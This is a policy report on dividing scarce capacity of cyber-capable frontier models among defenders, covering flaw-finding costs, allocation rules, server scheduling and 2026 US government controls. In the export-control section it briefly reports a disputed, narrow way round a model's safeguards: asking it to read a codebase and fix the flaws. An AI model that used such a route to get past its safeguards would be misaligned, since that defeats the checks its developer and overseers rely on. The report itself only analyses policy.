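The software that directs the model also affects how much a task costs. Lu and Chen (2026), in *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, ran the same model inside different agent programs on ten tasks that required finding and triggering a flaw. One program solved all ten for $8.58, while another solved five for $49.34. Each combination ran only once, so small differences mean little, but this one is nearly sixfold. Across all 200 runs, agents used 60% of their tokens to read code and work out how to trigger a flaw. Lu and Chen then built a tool that records what the agent has learned so it doesn't have to reread the same code.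 The tool cut costs by 18% for one agent and 24% for another without reducing success.

A claimant with inefficient tools can therefore appear to need more computing capacity than it does. WeLiveSecurity reports that a team at Arizona State University found about 300 flaws in the Linux kernel with older GPT models, about 600 after improving its workflow, and about 1,000 after training the models on known flaws. The team compared its results with the 479 flaws that Mythos had reportedly found. Before raising a claimant's allowance, a developer could check whether better tools would achieve the same result.

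### What a flaw costs to find

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, published by Anthropic in April, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report spending just under $20,000 on a thousand runs against OpenBSD. They found several dozen flaws, at a few hundred dollars each. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000. The run that found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the budget has to cover the failures as well. The team started with the files it ranked most likely to contain flaws, so later runs were less likely to find flaws than earlier ones.

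Other targets cost far less or far more. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) puts the cost of a working exploit for simple flaws in small web packages at about five cents, with no clear link between spending and success. Palo Alto Networks used more than $1 million of tokens to find just over two dozen critical flaws in its own code, according to SecurityWeek, or roughly $40,000 per flaw. That figure overstates the gap because it leaves out less serious flaws. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* reports that Mythos found only one minor flaw in cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, so a second search of cURL would probably be a poor use of scarce tokens.

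A developer can estimate when to stop by searching a program twice with equal effort. Suppose each search catches the same fraction *p* of the flaws that remain. If the program starts with *N* flaws, the first search finds *pN* and the second finds *p*(1 − *p*)*N*. Writing *n*₁ and *n*₂ for the two counts gives

*N* = *n*₁² / (*n*₁ − *n*₂)

HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* gives an invented example in which a first search finds 800 flaws and a second finds 720. If each search finds the same share of the remaining flaws, the program started with about 8,000, and a third search should find about 648 of the 6,480 left. If the second search had found only 80, the estimated total would be about 889 and a third search would find about eight. HackerOne sells flaw-finding services and benefits from large estimates, but the formula probably underestimates the total, because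 flaws that survive two searches tend to be harder to find.

Tokens are only part of the cost of a repair. In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) add up the costs of generating reports, checking them, preparing fixes and reviewing those fixes, then divide by the number of real reports. Suppose $20,000 of tokens produces 100 reports, half of them real, and an engineer costs $100 an hour. Checking takes four hours a report, or $40,000. Preparing 50 fixes at eight hours each costs another $40,000, and reviewing them at four hours each costs $20,000. Each repair then costs $2,400, of which tokens account for $400. Halving the price of tokens would save $200 a repair, while halving the checking time would save $400.

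When AISI tested its own cloud systems, one model used less than £150 in tokens to find a five-step route to other users' data, and the whole two-week project used less than £1,000, according to *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*. Asking a model to read the source code was the easiest method to set up, but it took the most staff time because experienced engineers had to separate the serious reports from the rest.

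### Four ways to divide 100 units

Suppose a developer can produce 100 units of inference a day. A defence agency asks for 50, a group of grid operators for 30, a group of open-source maintainers for 20 and a software firm for 60. The requests total 160.

Under *strict priority*, the developer fills each request completely before starting the next. If it serves the claimants in the order above, the first three use all 100 units and the software firm gets nothing. Rated orders have this effect on customers without a rating.

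Under *proportional shares*, every claimant gets the same fraction of its request. The fraction is 100/160, or 62.5%, which gives 31.25, 18.75, 12.5 and 37.5 units.

*Max-min fairness* raises every claimant's share together until one has all it asked for, then divides what is left among the others. An equal split would be 25 units each, but the maintainers want only 20, so their spare five units go to the other three, who end up with 26.7 each. The name comes from the aim of making the smallest share as large as possible.

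These rules ignore how much good each claimant would do, except for the order in strict priority. Suppose the developer gives the claimants weights of 3, 3, 2 and 1, and assumes that each one's benefit is its weight times the square root of its share. Quadrupling a share then doubles the benefit. One more unit for a claimant with weight *w* and share *x* adds about

*w* / (2√*x*)

If this figure is higher for one claimant than for another, moving a unit to the claimant with the higher figure increases the total. The best split therefore makes the figures equal, which requires shares proportional to the squares of the weights, or 9 : 9 : 4 : 1. Dividing 100 units this way would give the grid operators about 39, but they want only 30, so they get 30. The other three split the remaining 70 in the ratio 9 : 4 : 1 and get 45, 20 and 5.

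| Rule | Defence agency | Grid operators | Maintainers | Software firm | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 46.6 |
| Proportional shares | 31.25 | 18.75 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 43.0 |
| Max-min fairness | 26.7 | 26.7 | 20 | 26.7 | 45.1 |
| Best split for these weights | 45 | 30 | 20 | 5 | 47.7 |

Strict priority does nearly as well as the best split here because the priority order happens to match the weights. It falls short because the last five units it gives the agency add 1.1 to the total, whereas they would add 2.2 at the software firm. Proportional shares do worst because the largest request comes from the claimant with the lowest weight.

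The square root is a convenient assumption. The best split depends on the shape of the curve, and is more even when returns fall faster. If benefit rose with the logarithm of the share, as success in AISI's exercises did with tokens per attempt, one more unit would add *w*/*x*. The best shares would then be proportional to the weights instead of their squares, giving a split of 37.5, 30, 20 and 12.5.

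Thresholds have the opposite effect. If the firm's smallest useful job takes ten units, five units a day achieve nothing, and the "best" split scores 45.5, less than strict priority. The developer could solve this by letting the firm save one day's units and run the job the next day.

### When the weights are wrong

The developer has to guess the weights, and claimants will dispute them. If the software firm's product runs the grid operators' control rooms, the firm's true weight could be 3. If the agency keeps the flaws it finds secret, its weight could fall to 1. The next table recalculates the total benefit with these corrected weights and the same shares.

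| Rule | Weights as assumed (3, 3, 2, 1) | Firm's true weight is 3 | Firm's is 3, agency's is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | 46.6 | 46.6 | 32.4 |
| Proportional shares | 43.0 | 55.2 | 44.0 |
| Max-min fairness | 45.1 | 55.4 | 45.1 |
| 45, 30, 20, 5 | 47.7 | 52.2 | 38.8 |
| Best possible | 47.7 | 55.7 | 47.7 |

Max-min fairness does better than the other three rules in both corrected columns, and it comes within 6% of the best possible total in all three columns. In the last column, the split designed for the assumed weights falls 19% short of the best total, and strict priority falls 32% short. Small errors in the weights matter much less. If the firm's true weight were 1.5 instead of 1, the 45, 30, 20, 5 split would lose only half a percent.

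A developer that is fairly sure of its weights can therefore use them, even if they are somewhat inaccurate. One that might have the ranking backwards is better off starting near max-min fairness and moving away from it as evidence arrives. An operator whose failure would be catastrophic might still deserve a guaranteed minimum, because adding up benefits hides the damage from a single bad outcome.

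### Limits, reservations and queues

Developers can enforce shares on their servers in several ways. The simplest is a *rate limit*, a ceiling on the tokens an account may use each minute or day. It prevents runaway use. SecurityWeek reports that one unnamed company ran up a $500 million bill for Claude in a month because it had set no limits on its employees' licences. But a ceiling doesn't guarantee any capacity. If the four claimants have ceilings of 45, 30, 20 and 5 units and long prompts reduce the day's output to 80, the ceilings don't determine who gets less. And if the agency is idle, a firm at its ceiling can't use the agency's units.

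*Reserved throughput* guarantees a claimant a certain rate, usually by keeping machines or part of their capacity free. This suits grid operators, who can't predict when they will be attacked. A soft reserve would let others use the spare capacity when the operators don't need it.

A *batch queue* holds jobs with no urgent deadline and runs them when machines have spare capacity. OpenAI and Google both sell such services, often at a large discount, according to *Competitive Non-Clairvoyant KV-Cache Scheduling for LLM Inference* (2026). The maintainers' scans could run this way, using the units that the operators reserve but don't need.

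*Priority scheduling* ranks each request, and the server takes the highest-ranked first. This makes good use of the machines, but low-ranked requests may never run if higher-ranked ones keep arriving. A developer can prevent this by raising a request's rank the longer it waits, or by capping how much each high-ranked claimant may use.

The methods work best together. In the example, the developer could reserve the operators' 30 units, put the maintainers' scans in the batch queue, and give the agency priority up to a ceiling of 45. The firm would have five guaranteed units and could use whatever the others left idle.

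### The cost of interrupting a job

A server can start high-priority requests soonest if it can interrupt jobs already in progress, but interrupting them uses up capacity. Each request's KV cache, its record of the text so far, takes up fast memory on the chips. When that memory fills up, the server has to pause some requests, as *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) explains.

The server can copy the paused request's record to slower memory and bring it back later, or delete it and recompute it from the text. Copying is often so slow that deleting is better. *Stream2LLM* (2026) describes a system that predicts both delays from measurements of each type of chip and picks the faster option. The same recomputation might take 50 milliseconds on one chip and 200 milliseconds on an older one.

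According to *ThunderAgent* (2026), the computation needed to rebuild an agent's record grows with the square of its length, so a record of 200,000 tokens takes 100 times as much computation to rebuild as one of 20,000. Pausing ten agents with 20,000 tokens each frees as much memory as pausing one with 200,000, and rebuilding their records takes a tenth of the computation. The system therefore pauses the shortest first. This saves capacity but delays claimants with small jobs. A developer that uses it should check that maintainers with short scans aren't always the ones who wait.

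A server can avoid many interruptions by serving urgent users between an agent's short requests. But the agent's record stays in memory while the agent runs a test or waits for a reply, and if a new user's work pushes the record out, the server has to rebuild it. *CacheWise* (2026), a system for coding agents, reduces this problem by choosing the waiting request that needs the least new memory.

Switching models takes more time. *Towards Multi-Model LLM Schedulers* (2026) measured the delay when a server pauses one job, unloads its model, runs a more urgent job and then returns to the first. The delay depended mainly on the size of the paused job's model, regardless of which model replaced it. Anthropic therefore has an advantage in an emergency. Mythos and Fable share weights, so an urgent Mythos request can displace a Fable user without unloading a model, whereas OpenAI may lose time swapping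 in its separate Cyber models.

A server that reacts to every change in priority could spend much of its time moving records around. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) proposes letting each request produce a set number of tokens before the server can remove it. After that, the server reconsiders only each time the total doubles. With a first threshold of 256 tokens, for example, it would reconsider at 512, 1,024 and 2,048. Urgent users wait slightly longer, but the machines complete more work overall.

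### Schedulers that count tokens

Most commercial systems serve requests in the order they arrive, according to *Equinox* (2025), so a claimant that launches thousands of agents at once can fill the queue and delay everyone else. Rate limits reduce this problem but leave machines idle when some users send few requests.

*Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (2024) introduced the Virtual Token Counter, a method adapted from network engineering that keeps a running total of the tokens each client has received. When there is room for another request, the server takes one from the client with the lowest total. It updates the totals after every new token, so it doesn't have to predict how long an answer will be.

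A weighted version can enforce unequal shares. For the split in the example, the server would divide each client's tokens by its share before adding them to that client's total. Serving 9,000 tokens to the agency adds 200 to the agency's total (9,000/45), and serving 1,000 tokens to the software firm adds 200 to the firm's total (1,000/5). As long as both have work waiting, the agency gets nine tokens for every one the firm gets. When the agency has nothing to run, its capacity automatically goes to the others.

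The counter needs a correction when a client returns after being idle. Suppose the firm stops work overnight with its total at 1 million while everyone else's rises to 5 million. Without the correction, the server would serve only the firm in the morning until it had used 20 million tokens and caught up. The scheduler prevents this by raising a returning client's total to match those of the clients still active, so idle time earns no credit. That is sensible for ordinary work, but a hospital that used nothing for six months gets no extra capacity on the day of an attack, so emergencies need a reserve outside the counter.

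Raw token counts can also be misleading. Reading a long prompt and writing a long answer strain different parts of the hardware, so two users with equal totals may occupy the machines very differently. *Ensuring Fair LLM Serving Amid Diverse Applications* (2024) gives different weights to input tokens, output tokens and the hidden instructions that applications add, and compares each user's total with what is normal for that application. *Equinox* keeps two counters for each user, one for the service they receive and one for the hardware their requests occupy.

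The developer should weight each type of token by the machine time it takes, because a quota in raw tokens would count a token reread from a file the same as a token written for a new exploit. Prices show how large the differences between token types can be. One widely repeated estimate put a single attempt at AISI's corporate network at $12,500, by charging all 100 million tokens at Mythos Preview's output price. Crosley (2026), in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, points out that AISI later priced runs of that size at about $85 with Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview costs five times as much per token, which explains only a small part of the gap. At $85, the average token cost far less than Opus's normal input price of $5 per million, so most of the tokens must have been text that the servers had already processed, which Anthropic bills at a discount.

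Two recent systems for agents get more work out of the same machines. ThunderAgent treats an agent's whole job as one unit, and CacheWise favours requests whose records are already in memory. But the CacheWise rule gives an advantage to claimants whose jobs are already running. A power company with a new request could wait behind a software firm's long scan even though the power company has used far less capacity. A developer could let the system reorder requests freely for a few minutes, then make up any claimant's shortfall against its share before the hour ends.

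### Inflated requests and hoarding

Each rule for dividing capacity rewards a different kind of exaggeration. Under proportional shares, a software firm that asks for 120 units instead of 60 raises its share from 37.5 to 54.5, mostly at the expense of honest claimants. Under strict priority, the top claimant gains most by overstating its need. If the agency asks for 80 units, the operators get 20 and the maintainers get nothing. Under the weighted rule, a claimant gains by exaggerating its importance. Persuading the developer to double the firm's weight would raise its share from 5 units to 16.5.

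Under max-min fairness, the firm gains nothing it can use by asking for more than it needs. It gets 26.7 units whether it asks for 60 or 600. However, it can cheat by registering two subsidiaries that each ask for 30 units. There are then five claimants with 20 units each, and the firm collects 40. Splitting also gets around the token counter. The developer therefore has to group accounts by who directs the work, as the FCC came to do with bidding credits.

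A claimant that requests capacity honestly may still be able to manage with fewer tokens. Parekh quotes an executive at Palo Alto Networks as saying that the company cut its use of Mythos by having it plan an attack on test systems, then passing the plan to Opus 4.7, a cheaper model, to carry out. UiPath, which makes automation software, had a set of instructions that used about 150,000 tokens before each investigation began. A claimant has little reason to look for such savings while its tokens are free.

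Basing next month's quota on this month's use makes the problem worse. Palo Alto Networks would lose part of its quota for economising, while a company that rescanned clean code every night would keep all of its quota. Claimants would also rush to use up their tokens at the end of the month, as government departments do with their budgets. A better rule would base quotas on repairs and let claimants return tokens they don't need without losing the right to ask for them later.

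### Unused quota, expiry and review

Unused server time is lost, so a daily quota should normally expire at the end of the day. But under a strict daily limit, a maintainer with 5 million tokens a day could never complete a job that needs 30 million, as The Last Ones does. Letting claimants save a limited amount, perhaps up to a week's quota, would allow such jobs without letting them build up large stocks. Claimants should book these larger jobs in advance, or several might use their saved tokens at the same busy time.

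The developer can also limit the tokens each job uses. AISI divides the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. It finds that as the limit rises, this cost per success falls at first, then rises again as the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. A claimant can use a few dozen trial runs to find the limit with the lowest cost per success, and apply it to most jobs. It could then use the saved tokens for new attempts, and keep a larger limit for the few targets that justify a long search.

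Quotas should also have an end date. AISI found that newer models gain more than older ones from the same number of extra tokens, and solve some tasks with fewer tokens. A share set for one version of Mythos may therefore be too large or too small for the next. The release of each new model is a natural time to reset shares, and a monthly review would catch changes in between.

At a review, the developer should look at what a claimant's last few units achieved, because the average can mislead. In the earlier example of marginal benefits, the software firm's 4 billion tokens led to 81 repairs, about 20 for each billion, but only three came from the last billion. The developer can measure this by raising some claimants' shares by a tenth for two weeks, lowering others by the same amount, and comparing the repairs. The changes are small enough to do little harm, and a claimant can't fake the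 result by asking for more. It could still report trivial fixes as serious ones, so someone else should check a sample.

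## Choosing who decides, and on what terms

Somebody has to approve the weights, reserves and reviews that divide a model's capacity. In April 2026 Anthropic chose its own partners for Mythos. By mid-July, according to press reports, the White House was choosing partners for both Anthropic and OpenAI. Congress passed no law giving the White House that role, and the administration hasn't published the rules it uses.

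### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June, about five weeks after the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add 70 companies, President Trump signed an order that gave officials a part in choosing. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a powerful new model goes through three steps:

1. The Director of the NSA decides whether it is a *covered frontier model*, using a classified test of its cyber abilities.
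2. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together select the *trusted partners*, who get early access.

Developers take part voluntarily, and the order states that it does not authorize any requirement that they get a licence before releasing a model. It also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a hospital that officials pass over can't sue them under the order.

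Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the 30 days run before release to trusted partners, although some press reports described them as a wait before public release. The order does not limit how long the partners' early access may last, so a model could stay with the government and a few companies indefinitely. It also does not define a trusted partner or mention computing capacity, though partners need tokens as well as permission to use a model.

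The order tells CISA to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". But it provides no new money, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds it unclear how agencies will pay for the expanded services. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to work with industry to make the best models widely available to their own staff, so the government was seeking a share for itself while helping to choose the other claimants.

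### The June export controls

On 12 June, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. US export rules treat letting a foreign national use controlled technology inside the United States as an export, so the letter also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including US power companies.

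Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the document as an "is-informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence. Commerce regularly sends such letters to stop chip shipments to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), but it had never before used one to cover every foreigner in the world.

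Lutnick cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military intelligence could use, but gave no reason for restricting these two models, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way round Fable's safeguards, which was to ask the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said other public models could also do this. The administration's position was that Amazon had raised the problem and Anthropic hadn't responded seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Outsiders can't judge who was right, because Commerce published neither the letter nor the evidence.

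Lutnick relaxed the controls in stages. A letter of 26 June let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, along with their foreign employees. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts the number at about 100, roughly half of those that had access earlier in the month. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable remained unavailable until the controls ended on 30 June, and both models returned the next day.

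In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity. DW reports that Lutnick could bring back the controls if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that, even after the licence requirement ended, Anthropic at first restored Mythos 5 only to US organisations that the government had approved, and promised to coordinate with officials before adding the other Glasswing partners.

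### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary system

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners. OpenAI stated only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, whereas *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that the government approved them. Officials who approve the list can decide who is on it, rather than only object to names they are shown.

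OpenAI objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration cleared a broad launch by 8 July, so the restriction lasted less than two weeks.

Critics concluded that the order had created a licensing system in all but name. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made this argument on the day GPT-5.6 launched. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) makes it at greater length and treats the controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. The White House maintains that participation is voluntary. OpenAI did agree to the request, but only two weeks after a competitor lost its two best models in one evening.

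### The trusted partner list

*The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 July that the partner lists for Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak now required government approval. The evidence is thin, since the report relies on two anonymous sources who spoke to CNBC, but it fits what both companies had announced about their June launches.

The administration finished its framework for covered models by the 1 August deadline. It would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). Some details came out after a meeting with large technology companies on 4 August. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported an exemption for cheaper models that anyone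 can download.

That exemption might spare many small developers, but they couldn't read the text to find out. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House had previewed the framework to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it. In October it was still unclear what the framework covered and who had seen it, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two criticisms are not independent. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

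The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes trusted partner status as perhaps one of the most sought-after positions in corporate America, in a programme that outsiders don't understand. The law firm A&O Shearman advised companies to approach the relevant agencies early and position themselves for selection. That is sensible advice when nobody has published criteria, but it favours companies that can afford lobbyists in Washington.

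As of early December, an organisation can apply for access to a released model under Anthropic's or OpenAI's published rules, although Anthropic reviews applicants for its top tier with the government. There are no published criteria for early access to an unreleased covered model. The list of who gets access matters most in this early period, because defenders have their longest lead over attackers and a developer may have the least spare capacity, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5.

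### The clearinghouse

The order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House launched on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. Companies and agencies send in flaws that AI has found. The clearinghouse removes duplicates and checks that the flaws are real. Engineers from industry and government then rank the flaws and help fix them. The clearinghouse passes reports to software makers through VINCE, a disclosure platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, the clearinghouse will also use models such as Mythos to search for flaws.

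Gold Eagle cannot force a company to fix anything. At the launch the administration hadn't specified which agency would run it day to day, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). The Record places it in the Treasury, while *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon as joint managers. Gold Eagle's role in choosing who gets a model is also unclear. Constantin's July report describes the White House as controlling access through Gold Eagle, but the White House's announcement (2026) mentions only flaws and repairs, and K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) treats the model-access framework as a separate programme.

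Even in its official role, a clearinghouse could reduce a shortage, because one of its aims is to stop several organisations from scanning the same software. In the simplified case, three claimants request 13 billion tokens a day and the developer can produce 10 billion. Suppose each claimant plans to use 1.5 billion tokens a day to scan the same operating system. If one scan serves all three, requests drop to 10 billion, which the developer can meet in full.

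But a repeated scan can still be useful if the first one caught few of the program's flaws. The clearinghouse can check by counting how many reports arrive twice, and it should cancel later scans only when most reports do. Scans with the same model probably overlap more than independent ones would, so a second scan with a different model is often the better use of tokens.

All of this depends on companies reporting the flaws they find. Shane Barney, a former government security chief, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that the government had given little detail about how it would protect companies that report, especially when a flaw has no fix yet. A 2015 law gives some protection by shielding companies from lawsuits over shared threat information. That law was due to expire on 30 September 2026, and a White House official said in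 July that the project would be "fundamentally challenged" unless Congress renewed the law. The clearinghouse is also a tempting target for attackers because it holds a list of unpatched flaws.

### Comparing four deciders

The developer, the executive branch, the clearinghouse and an independent body each have some of what a good decision needs.

| | Developer | Executive branch | Clearinghouse | Independent body |
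|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Capacity, the model's abilities, each user's tokens | Threats and attackers | Flaws and repairs across many sectors | Whatever others must disclose to it |
| Conflicts of interest | Sells to claimants, competes with some, uses the same machines | Wants a share, and may want some flaws kept secret | Belongs to agencies that also use the models | Depends on who funds it |
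| Speed | Minutes to hours | Hours to stop access, 19 days to restore it in June | Continuous for flaws | Slow for individual cases |
| Accountability | Customers and competitors | Voters, Congress and courts, but the order gives claimants no rights | Through its parent agencies | Published decisions, if its charter requires them |
| Legal basis | Ownership and contract | Export controls and the Defense Production Act; the order itself is voluntary | Voluntary sharing under the 2015 law | Needs a contract or a new law |

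There are good reasons to leave daily allocation with developers. Only the developer can see directly how long requests are waiting and which claimants leave their tokens unused, and it can move capacity to a hospital within minutes of an attack. A claimant that Anthropic rejects can try OpenAI or Google, whereas a company that officials leave off a single government list has nowhere else to go.

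The main objection is that a developer knows much less about the rest of the economy. Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, published a paper arguing that no company can see all the technology used in communications, energy, finance and industrial control, so private choices will leave some sectors exposed. Glasswing's first group covered power and water poorly, which supports this argument. The paper also warns that access gives a company an advantage over competitors without it. Comcast employees wrote the paper, and Comcast, a communications company, could gain from wider access, but the point about competition applies to any industry.

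Officials may know that a foreign state has hacked into several water utilities but be unable to tell Anthropic. They can also weigh every sector's needs and every developer's models together, and voters can remove the president they work for. Even some opponents of the June controls accept that the government needs some power here. In its statement, Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe releases through a process set by law, and the Center for American Progress concedes that the controls may have been legitimate.

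But the government is also a claimant. Under the order, the NSA helps design the test for covered models and decides which models pass the threshold, while its parent department helps design the framework for choosing partners. The NSA also uses the models and may prefer to leave some of the flaws it finds unpatched. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that one agency both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

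Secrecy makes favouritism harder to rule out. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving the Republican National Committee early access before an election and refusing the Democrats, though it has no evidence that this has happened. But the administration had been fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's supply-chain label, so the company's rivals and customers had reason to wonder whether the June controls were punishment. A published explanation could have reassured them.

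The June controls also set defenders back. If openly available models trail the best restricted ones by about eight months, defenders lost at most 8% of the head start Mythos 5 gave them during the 19 days they went without it. That loss might be reasonable if it helped close a serious hole in the safeguards, but it would be a waste if Anthropic was right that the hole was minor.

The clearinghouse has information that neither developers nor officials have. A developer can see that a software firm found 50 flaws, but the clearinghouse may learn whether the firm's customers got the patches. That makes it a good source of evidence for reviewing shares but a poor place to set them, because the reports companies send it would then determine how many tokens each company gets. A company that was slow to repair its flaws would have a reason to stop reporting them, and others would send in trivial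 findings to look productive.

An independent body has the advantage of neither selling the model nor needing it. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to check how the government assesses models, while agencies keep the final decisions. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on developers' money. But they do depend on government money, often from the Pentagon, so they would be less independent in a dispute between an agency and a hospital over the same tokens.

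Speed is also a problem. A hearing over Mythos that took as long as the FCC's hearings on radio licences would outlast the model. An independent body is therefore better suited to writing criteria, hearing appeals and auditing results than to making daily decisions.

The functions can be divided accordingly. The developer would allocate tokens under criteria it wrote with others. Officials could ask for a share and object to particular recipients, but would have to give reasons to someone outside the agency that wants the tokens. The clearinghouse would supply evidence about repairs, and the independent body would settle disputes.

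### Proposals for outside rules

Aspen Digital bases its proposal, *Responsible Advanced Access*, on how the security industry learned to handle newly discovered flaws. At first, researchers sometimes published flaws before vendors could fix them, and companies treated the researchers as attackers. From the late 1980s, coordinating bodies such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon developed rules for telling the vendor first and giving it time to fix the flaw. Researchers gained some legal protection, and users got faster fixes.

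The paper wants a public framework for access to powerful models that answers five questions:

- Who is eligible, and how do they apply?
- What must participants do in return, such as sharing what they learn?
- In what order do groups get access?
- Who brings the parties together?
- Who writes the rules and punishes misuse?

The paper recommends using existing forums, such as the advisory committees that already link companies with government, rather than creating a new licensing agency. These forums could be put to use quickly and would be fairly easy to accept. But the comparison with flaw disclosure is limited, because tokens run out, while one researcher's report doesn't use up another's. Even with the five questions answered, someone would still have to decide how many tokens a utility gets when a bank wants the same machines.

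The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA. The criteria would depend on what an organisation does, so a regional power company could qualify because it runs part of the grid, whether or not it had a lobbyist.

A more ambitious approach would give the decision to a regulator accountable to elected representatives and forbid any developer to decide alone. The argument is that even a neutral-sounding rule, such as serving "credible defenders" first, requires political judgment about whose defence matters. A company's staff may be honest and well informed but still have no mandate to make that judgment.

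The Center for American Progress focuses on limiting executive power. Its proposal would let a president restrict a model temporarily, but would require public disclosure, let affected parties go to court and possibly let Congress overturn the decision. These rules would have forced Commerce to explain the June controls.

The *Chokepoint State* article warns that making the current process mandatory by law would entrench the largest companies, because only developers were to help write the framework. OpenAI already favours compulsory testing of advanced models. One of its executives told Politico, "We don't think any specific lab should be making that decision unilaterally." The article's objection would hold if Congress adopted the existing framework unchanged, but it would be weaker against a law that opened the drafting to hospitals, small developers and the public.

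Officials can reasonably object to publishing everything, because a published test of cyber abilities would show hostile states what the NSA looks for, and developers could train a model to score just below the threshold. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the detailed tests classified while publishing a simpler measure, such as the computing power used in training, so that developers know when to expect a review. This argument for secrecy doesn't apply to the criteria for choosing partners, because attackers learn little from a rule that water utilities may apply for access.

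### What the bills in Congress cover

Members of Congress raised questions about the June controls within a week. Their letter to Lutnick of 18 June, published by Rep. Liccardo's office as *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), called the controls a significant new use of export powers. But the bills since then mainly deal with testing and releasing models.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Tech Policy Press describes two other proposals. The Great American Artificial Intelligence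 Act would require transparency, independent audits and security testing, and the AI Incident Reporting Act would require Commerce to tell congressional leaders about serious incidents. None of the provisions described in either source sets rules for who gets access to a restricted model, or how much.

This gap could become more important if one of the bills passes. A regulator that can stop a public release will probably allow some models to go to selected defenders instead, as Commerce did in June. More models would then be restricted, and no law would govern which defenders get them. The simplest remedy would be for the independent audits to cover a developer's allocation records as well as its safety tests.

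### Minimum terms for a fair process

Claimants need some protection against mistakes and favouritism, whoever decides. The disputes of 2026 suggest five terms that a developer or government could adopt without revealing how a model attacks software.

The decider should publish its criteria before taking applications, including who may apply, how it ranks claimants and what share of capacity it has reserved for each group. Otherwise, applicants' best strategy is to cultivate officials or account managers. If the criteria change, existing members should have to meet the new ones too, or the list will gradually fill with organisations that qualified under older rules.

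A claimant that loses a decision should get a reason, which can be a single sentence. Without one, a utility can't tell whether to improve its logins, hire engineers or send better evidence of the harm an attack would do. When the reason is classified, officials can give it to a reviewer with security clearance and tell the claimant they have done so.

The claimant should also be able to appeal to someone who didn't make the decision and won't receive the tokens. The appeal has to be quick, because if shares last a month, a ten-day appeal takes up a third of that time. A vetted claimant that disputes the size of its share could keep a small allowance while it waits, but one that has failed vetting should not, because the allowance could give a criminal access to the model.

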